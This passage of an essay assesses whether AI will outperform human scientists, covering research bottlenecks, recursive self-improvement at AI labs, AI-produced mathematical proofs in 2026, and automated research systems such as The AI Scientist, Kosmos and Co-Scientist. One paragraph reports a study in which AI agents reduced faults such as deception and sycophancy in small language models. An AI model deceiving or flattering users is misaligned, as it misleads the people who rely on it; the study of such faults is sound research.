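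The seven-hour figure should be treated with some caution. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that software developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, and scientists' estimates may be no better. Google also sells the product. The backlog is harder to dismiss, since Google has no obvious interest in reporting that its customers have more ideas than they can use.

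Saved time could even go into work that advances a field very little. In *Could AI Slow Science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when traffic is held up at a tollbooth. They think the bottleneck is largely the human capacity to absorb new work and form new theories from it. When a field produces more papers than its members can read, they tend to rely on work that is already famous, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed.

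Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could make a bad theory last longer. Astronomers once preserved the theory that the planets orbit the Earth by adding epicycles, small circles on which the planets supposedly moved as they went round it. Better software could have improved the theory's predictions without bringing anyone closer to putting the Sun at the centre.

It is hard to tell how much of the paradox is real, because progress is harder to measure than the number of papers. The disagreement between Bloom and Fort over whether ideas are getting harder to find shows how much the answer depends on the measure used. The argument also assumes that people will continue to do the reading. If AI could read the whole literature and recognise the idea that matters, the step the argument treats as the bottleneck would be automated too.

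Laboratories might produce more but shallower work even if every scientist used AI sensibly. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a researcher who searches for a project and then decides how long to develop it. When AI shortens the search, the researcher becomes choosier about which projects to take on but also leaves each one sooner, because the next good project is quicker to find. The researcher's own rewards rise, but each project taken on is less developed than it would have been without AI. A science that needs a few finished results more than many half-finished ones could therefore lose out.

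### Google's own speed-up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Google reported that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Yet AI research should be the easiest science to speed up, because nearly all of it happens on computers, it doesn't have to wait for cells to grow, and the companies that do it have the best models and strong reasons to use them.

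In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran without people.

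Both accounts can be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on its old trend, if further improvements have become harder to find. The frequency of releases, four in five weeks, is also not a measure of capability. Argon was the first of the four models, so conditions may have changed since then. Neither account settles the matter, because a company has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview.

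Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, propose a way to tell whether AI progress has become self-reinforcing. They calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, must increase the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or compute. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

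They also list possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, and good data. Human labour would be a bottleneck if AI could do only some parts of research, for instance because it lacked research judgement. A shortage of compute would slow AI research without giving anyone a reason to hire more scientists.

### Whether the bottlenecks will last

The main reply to these arguments is that a bottleneck lasts only until someone automates it too. If AI also makes the last step of the ten-step project 100 times faster, the project takes about three days instead of ten months. The second person, who could have almost doubled the laboratory's speed before this change, is then no use to it. People may therefore be most valuable shortly before they stop being needed. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually automates every task on which growth depends.

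Historical evidence gives the reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from automating one weak link after another. The figure is uncertain because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved hardly any faster than people did, and the 87% figure would not hold.

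The main dispute is over how long the process will take. If automation continues at its historical pace in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. A future in which every task is eventually automated looks the same for the next 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, because the author thinks automation will come much earlier. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI companies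 to how seriously each side takes weak links. Both sides expect backlogs along the way, so the backlogs of 2026 don't show which side is right.

The most stubborn bottlenecks in research are physical. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) acknowledges that even automated laboratories have to wait for cell lines to grow and reactions to finish, and that they are expensive and suit only some fields. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need. But physical delays are the weakest argument for paying scientists, because shortening the queue for facilities would take more instruments rather than more people. A project that needs someone to pipette or collect samples may need a technician rather than a scientist, and only until robots become cheaper.

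Better thinking can also shorten physical work. Suppose exactly one of ten hypotheses is correct and each takes a month to test. A laboratory that tests them one at a time in random order would take five and a half months on average to find the correct one. If an AI system could reliably put that hypothesis first, the laboratory would need only one month. Better choices could not shorten the search further, because the test itself would still take a month.

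Institutions also delay research, as when an ethics committee reviews a trial, a regulator decides whether to approve a drug, or a journal looks for referees. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could hold up automation even after it becomes technically possible. Governments can change such rules, but some should stay, because trial volunteers need protection from careless researchers, whether human or machine. However, a rule that only creates work for the people it requires is a weak argument for a research budget, and taxpayers could reasonably ask for a different rule.

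The remaining bottlenecks are cognitive tasks that scientists think of as their own: choosing what to test, noticing that a result is wrong, and making sense of it. In *Conjecture Machines*, Vivek Natarajan of Google DeepMind warns that one invented claim on the tenth page can invalidate everything an AI system has written, and that catching it may take a scientist with deep expertise. Expert checking is therefore scarce and valuable for now, but it is also the kind of bottleneck that better AI is most likely to relieve, since no law of nature or statute requires the checker to be human.

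Mathematics already has a partial substitute for the human checker, since a computer can verify a formal proof line by line without waiting for a referee. Thang Luong, who led work on one of Google DeepMind's mathematical systems, still expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. This would slow mathematics if a person has to understand one theorem before anyone can prove the next, but if machines can build on proofs that no person has read, only human understanding would fall behind.

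## What AI has done in mathematics

The best evidence that AI will outperform people at research comes from mathematics and from theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can and cannot do efficiently. During 2026, AI models settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, and in one case for more than 160 years. How strongly these results suggest that AI will outperform people in science generally depends on how much of the work people still did and how closely other sciences resemble mathematics.

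### Why mathematics came first

Testing a mathematical idea takes no laboratory. A computer can try a construction, find that it fails and try another within minutes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that build candidate solutions, scores the results and alters the programs that score best. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of those results in a few months, so the main advantage at that stage was that AlphaEvolve could work in many areas at once.

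Mathematicians also have an unusually easy way to check whether an answer is right. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it once somebody has written the proof in a language such as Lean.

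If a proof has no formal version, experts have to check it. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By September one of OpenAI's models could turn a major new proof into a formal Lean version in 17 hours.

Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians intended. If someone defined prime numbers wrongly, Lean could certify a valid proof about the wrong numbers. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

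Lean has also had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. But the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on 20 November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. He gives no exact numbers, but AI models produced both groups of results, so the difference suggests that the reliability of AI results depends heavily on the checker.

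According to an essay in Boston Review, AI companies started with mathematics because they see it as the purest form of reasoning and therefore the supreme challenge for AI.

### From a benchmark to a Millennium Prize problem

Superhuman AI mathematicians were still a forecast in September 2025, when Sanjeev Arora spoke about them at a forum in Heidelberg (Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*). In July 2025, the best AI model had solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

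Open problems are a better test of research than benchmarks, because the people who write a benchmark know the answers. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives somewhat more such pairs than points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the disproof emerged while the company was evaluating an unreleased model, and that it has already inspired further work. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

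By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such formulas pass a simple test, which shows that they can be reversed near every point, then formulas of the same kind reverse them everywhere. The counterexample shows this is false for lists of three or more numbers. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, 2026) notes that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the test and finding two different lists that the formulas turn into the same one.

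A much larger effort followed on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer is yes. A smooth external force can drive a fluid from rest into a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster, while its total energy stays finite.

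After posing the question, OpenAI's staff made decisions that resemble a research manager's more than a mathematician's. They told some groups of AI agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. When the agents solved a similar problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. They also had software collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

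Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces much of the mathematical strategy to two people outside the company, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built fluid flows out of an infinite sequence of layers that are well-behaved individually but not in combination. By 2023 they had produced infinite speeds in the equations for frictionless fluids, using an external force too rough to satisfy the prize's conditions. The AI agents completed the remaining step, making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

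### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, sorted into 372 groups. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026), so they needed none of the management that went into Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

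The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose you want to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split is very hard in large networks, but a fast algorithm can guarantee about 88% as many links as the best split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best split, and it implies similar limits for many other problems.

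In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She could not read the paper without AI help, and she found that its proof depended on a bizarre new code, unlike the ones she knew. This is evidence against the view that AI models can only recombine published methods. Other papers in the release showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, and that huge numbers can be multiplied in fewer steps than any method since the 1960s had needed. People had posed these problems but had not helped to prove the answers, and hardly anyone yet understood the proofs.

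The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later that month is the clearest case of a machine working alone. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the work. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced algorithms whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n, however small, so the hypothesis is false.

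Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens, roughly 9,000 times as many.

People contributed more once the answer was out. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recommends starting with a simpler proof that Ryan O'Donnell posted within days. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in 18 pages. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces Mazor and Pass's statement that the main ideas were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise them. In *OpenAI's claimed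 refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result and worked out that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That is more than any computer could store, so although the discovery changed what computer scientists believe about hard problems, it made no real one easier to solve.

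### The Riemann hypothesis and after

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one number in every ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from what this rule predicts by much more than the square root of n. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is a million.

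In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version. Human experts had already worked through that proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", which leaves it unclear how much of the thinking was his.

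Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables the determinant's minus signs make shortcuts possible. A 30-by-30 determinant takes tens of thousands of steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes a billion or more.

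Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n, the size of the table. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum that each company proved:

Anthropic: e^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: e^(c × (log n)^(5/4))

where c is a positive constant. A fixed power n^k equals e^(k × log n), so both expressions eventually overtake it, whatever k is. They remain far below the 2^n or so steps of the best known method, so nobody yet knows how hard the permanent really is.

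People still guide some of the work. On 2 December Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents guided by mathematician Carlo Pagano produced the proof, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026).

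### What remains open

According to a Yam News report, four Millennium problems were still at least partly open in late November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The 3-SAT algorithms do not come close to settling it. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that they don't even speed up the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

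The October release also looks less overwhelming when compared with the number of problems attempted. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. Some of the other problems may have been false leads or badly posed, but the model presumably failed on many of them.

Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes a problem on which AI has made progress without a breakthrough. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit.

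### Whether human proving is now marginal

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he did not expect ever again to be needed to prove a theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also quotes him as saying that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". The first statement, about his marginal product, matters more to someone deciding whether to pay him than the second, about the human share of theorems.

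The remark about AI's share is right for famous problems, since AI did most of the proving on those solved in the autumn of 2026. It is less certain for theorems in general, because mathematicians publish tens of thousands of papers a year and nobody has counted how many of the proofs in them come from AI.

One more person trying to prove a well-known conjecture now adds almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of each other and proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day. If one company had done nothing, the other would still have produced both results within days of when they first appeared. Losing one mathematician working on the same problems would have made even less difference.

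This applies only to problems that somebody gives to a capable AI model. In October, OpenAI had not yet released its best model for mathematics, and its staff chose which problems to try it on. A mathematician studying an obscure question might still have been the only one likely to answer it. Wider access to such models would make such cases rarer, though somebody would still have to give the model the question.

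The value of earlier human work is harder to judge. Without the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the Navier–Stokes agents might have taken much longer, or they might have invented another method. Nobody can rerun the search without it to find out. The method was certainly useful to the agents, but that doesn't mean future AI systems will need more work like it.

The average October result took about three hours of computing. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success required about 33 hours, including the failures. At an assumed $10 an hour, that would cost $330. A mathematician who needed six months, or about 1,000 hours, to prove the same thing would add only 33 cents of value an hour.

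Aaronson puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes work at $15 million or more, though OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it was several million. At $200,000 a year, $15 million would pay for 75 years of a mathematician's time. If Martínez-Zoroa could have closed the gap himself within a few years, paying him would have been much cheaper for anyone willing to wait. But this human cost advantage may not last long. At the same price per token, the core 3-SAT algorithm would have cost about $1,600.

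Human proving is therefore marginal in cost for most clearly stated problems that AI can already solve, and marginal in product for those that people have given it. But mathematics includes more than proving. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad 2026) objects to the assumption that AI's role in mathematics is simply to prove theorems. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh 2026) contrasts a "checklist model" of progress, in which mathematicians work through a list of major problems, with an open-ended one in which the aims keep changing. Nearly all the results of 2026 are items on a checklist that people wrote. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) expects mathematicians to spend more time deciding which mathematics is worth having.

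### Why other sciences may not follow

One reason to expect similar results in other fields is that OpenAI and Anthropic used general language models rather than specialised proving systems. A model that can invent a new code for the Unique Games Conjecture might also invent a good hypothesis about cancer. Checking once took a lot of work in mathematics too, and AI helped to reduce it. Kasirzadeh notes, for example, that AI systems have produced a complete formal version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

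But a good hypothesis is worth much less when testing it is expensive. Suppose an AI system succeeds once in every eleven attempts, about the rate in OpenAI's October release. If a computer can check each attempt, the ten failures waste only computing time. If each attempt is a drug candidate that costs a laboratory $50,000 to test, a success costs $550,000 on average. A promising result could still be a fluke, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test.

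Simulations can replace some of those experiments, but only where scientists already know enough to build an accurate one. A mathematical problem is different because its definitions and axioms determine what counts as a proof, and a machine can store all of them. No machine can deduce from axioms whether a new compound damages the liver, so a person or a machine still has to test it on living cells.

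## What AI has done in laboratory, data and computing research

Outside mathematics, AI research systems have produced findings about cells, neurons, human behaviour and AI itself. How strongly these findings support the premise that AI will outperform people depends on whether they were new, who confirmed them and how much of the work people did.

### The steps of an automated project

The AI Scientist, which does machine-learning research, is a useful example because it covers every step of a project. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how a later version of the system works. A user names a branch of machine learning, and the software does the rest:

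1. **Reading and hypothesis.** A language model writes a list of ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. **Experiment.** The model writes code and runs it. It tries many versions, keeps the best and builds the next ones from it. Once the basic method works, it adjusts the settings, runs the planned experiments and removes parts of the method to see which ones matter.
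3. **Analysis.** It plots the results and takes notes after each experiment, which it uses to plan the next one.
4. **Writing up.** It fills in a blank conference template section by section, and goes through 20 rounds of searching for papers to cite.
5. **Review.** The model writes five reviews of the paper, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

Other systems differ mainly in how they handle experiments. Kosmos analyses data scientists have already collected. A system connected to an automated laboratory sends instructions to robots, and Google's Co-Scientist proposes experiments for people to carry out.

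The automated review is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests. Yamada and colleagues tested it on conference papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%, the same as human reviewers had achieved in an earlier experiment. But the software accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17% of such papers. Human reviewers more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting about half of the papers that deserved acceptance.

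When papers are easy to produce, accepting bad ones is a worse fault than rejecting good ones. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them are good. At those error rates, the automated reviewer would accept 83 good papers and 468 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 48 good ones and 153 bad ones. About 24% of the papers accepted by human reviewers would be good, compared with 15% of those accepted by the automated reviewer.

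### AI research on AI

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome. The paper reported that an idea had not worked, which suited a workshop about disappointing results. The reviewers judged it worth presenting but did not repeat its experiments.

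The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked out the most promising material at each stage. The system would have written the same three papers without this filtering, as the team points out, along with others and at a greater total cost. But someone would then have had to find those three among the others, and choosing what to submit is part of a scientist's job.

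Newer systems have had more success, with varying amounts of human help. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper produced with one such system was accepted for a talk in the main programme of ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Human researchers had used the system as a tool, checked its work thoroughly and edited the manuscript.

The length of the tasks AI can complete is a better measure of progress than a few papers. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Yamada and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The time horizon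 was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

As in mathematics, failed attempts matter little if a computer can check whether an answer is correct. But if nobody can tell which answers are correct, a project that needs three tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of success, will succeed only one time in eight.

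In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared AI directly with experts. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is much stronger evidence for the premise than a workshop paper, because people and AI worked on the same problems. However, the conditions were favourable, since the faults were measurable and the models were small. Outperforming researchers on such problems does not necessarily speed up a whole research programme, and in October Google still saw no significant overall acceleration in its own AI research.

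### Findings in existing data

Kosmos, built by the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, and it then works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some of which analyse the data while others search the literature. It adds the results to a shared summary, which it uses to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites a paper or the code behind it.

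Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings:

| Finding | Was it new? | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling a mouse's brain makes it recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | No, the scientists who collected the data had found it but not yet published it | Comparison with those scientists' analysis |
| Humidity during heating strongly affects the efficiency of perovskite solar cells | No, but Kosmos also found a new link between solvent vapour and electric current | Comparison with a preprint, and a further analysis of the new link |
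| The number of connections per neuron follows the same type of distribution in several species | No | Comparison with a preprint |
| The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | Partly, since scientists knew of the correlation but not that it might be causal | A separate genetic analysis by people |
| A genetic variant may protect against type 2 diabetes by affecting the gene SSR1 | Partly, since it added support to an existing finding | Comparison with other genetic data |
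| In Alzheimer's disease, proteins around neurons decline after the protein tau builds up | The method of working out the timing was new | Repeated analyses and an independent dataset |
| Some neurons lose protective enzymes with age | Yes | An independent mouse dataset and data from human brains |

The last finding is a decline in enzymes called flippases in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Flippases keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane. If the fat reaches the outer side, it marks the cell for removal by the brain's immune cells. The scientists who had collected the data had not noticed the decline. The other datasets show a similar pattern, but they cannot show that the loss of flippases kills neurons. Testing that would require altering the enzymes in living cells or animals.

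Kosmos was better at analysing data than at interpreting the results. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results. The percentages imply that just 19 statements were interpretations, so the 57.9% is very rough. The SOD2 project fits the pattern. Kosmos and the human analysts each identified 32 proteins that might affect scarring, and 31 were the same. But Kosmos then explained SOD2's effect with a binding site that does not appear in the current prediction databases.

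Academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did the equivalent of 6.1 months of their own research. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each data analysis. More than half of the 4.1 months is time for reading 1,500 papers, most of which a specialist would probably never have opened.

Checking the claims also reduces the time saved. An average report contains 75 to 100 claims, of which 15 to 20 would be wrong at the measured accuracy. If an expert needed an hour per claim, checking one report would take about two weeks. That is still a large saving if the work would otherwise take six months, but people's work would account for most of the time still needed. Scientists also have to prepare the data, and Mitchener and colleagues found that preparing it differently could change Kosmos's results.

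### Experiments on proteins, cells and people

AlphaFold remains the best-known example of AI in biology. King notes that its public database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules. But people defined the problem, chose the training data and decided how to measure success.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that automate the choice of hypothesis. They propose ideas, criticise them and pit them against one another in simulated debates. Each idea has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a debate. Other agents combine and refine the leading ideas, and the cycle repeats. Most of the computing goes into checking the ideas against published papers and databases. A high rating therefore means that an idea fits what scientists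 already know and does well in debates, but the idea could still be false.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that the AI system helped identify existing drugs, and some combinations of them, that might be repurposed to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and that laboratory tests on cells supported these suggestions. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that expert scientists guided this work and decided which tests to run first. It describes the tests as an initial step that does not show the drugs would help patients.

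Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists two other results. Co-Scientist proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis, and tests on miniature livers grown from human cells supported them. It also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria transfer genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers at Imperial College had already discovered this mechanism but not published it, so the result was a good test of the system rather than a new discovery.

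Robin, a related system, proposes treatments and analyses the results of experiments that people carry out. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports that tests on cells supported one of Robin's candidate treatments for an eye disease. Nature Asia reports that treatments based on Robin's work would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. It also reports that the teams behind Robin and Co-Scientist both expect a scientist always to be involved.

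OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, where robots did most of the laboratory work, to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living ones. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed mixtures for plates with 384 tiny wells, and software rejected any plan the laboratory could not carry out. Robots combined the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow of a fluorescent protein. GPT-5 then analyzed the results and designed the next round.

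After six rounds in six months, a gram of the protein cost $422 to make, compared with $698 in the best published result. The recipe was new, and the same team confirmed it by testing the best mixtures again in larger containers. The cost per gram is

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

The cost per litre fell by about 23% and the yield rose by 27%, which together give the 40% saving.

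People made a large contribution to that result. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's staff wrote a standard protocol that used less of both. GPT-5 found mixtures that gave a higher yield from those smaller amounts. Staff also prepared and loaded the materials, bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and improved the DNA and cell extract halfway through the project. At about the same time, GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to the paper describing the earlier recipe. Results then improved sharply, but because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Before it received the paper, though, GPT-5 had suggested several ingredients that were crucial to the earlier recipe.

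Its success may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others, it produced six of them in clearly visible amounts.

Psychologists can automate more of an experiment because they can recruit participants online. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that writes theories of behaviour as computer programs. It finds questions for which the theories predict different answers, pays people online to answer them, and revises the theories to fit the results. In one set of experiments, 359 people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. In another, people guessed which object a speaker meant by an ambiguous word.

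Auto-Psych found theories that predicted people's answers better than leading published theories. For the word-guessing game, Prystawski and colleagues registered their analysis plan and then ran a larger experiment with 1,108 people. Two of the three new theories beat the best of Auto-Psych's starting theories. This was a demanding test because the system had already used older data to improve most of those starting theories. People chose the topics and the basic design of the experiments, and supplied the first theories.

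The new theories were also more complicated. The best theory of the word-guessing game had 17 adjustable parameters, while none of the starting theories had more than seven. Prystawski and colleagues found that some of the extra parts were unnecessary but many improved the predictions. They acknowledge that a theory can predict behaviour well without giving psychologists a satisfying explanation.

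### How automated research goes wrong

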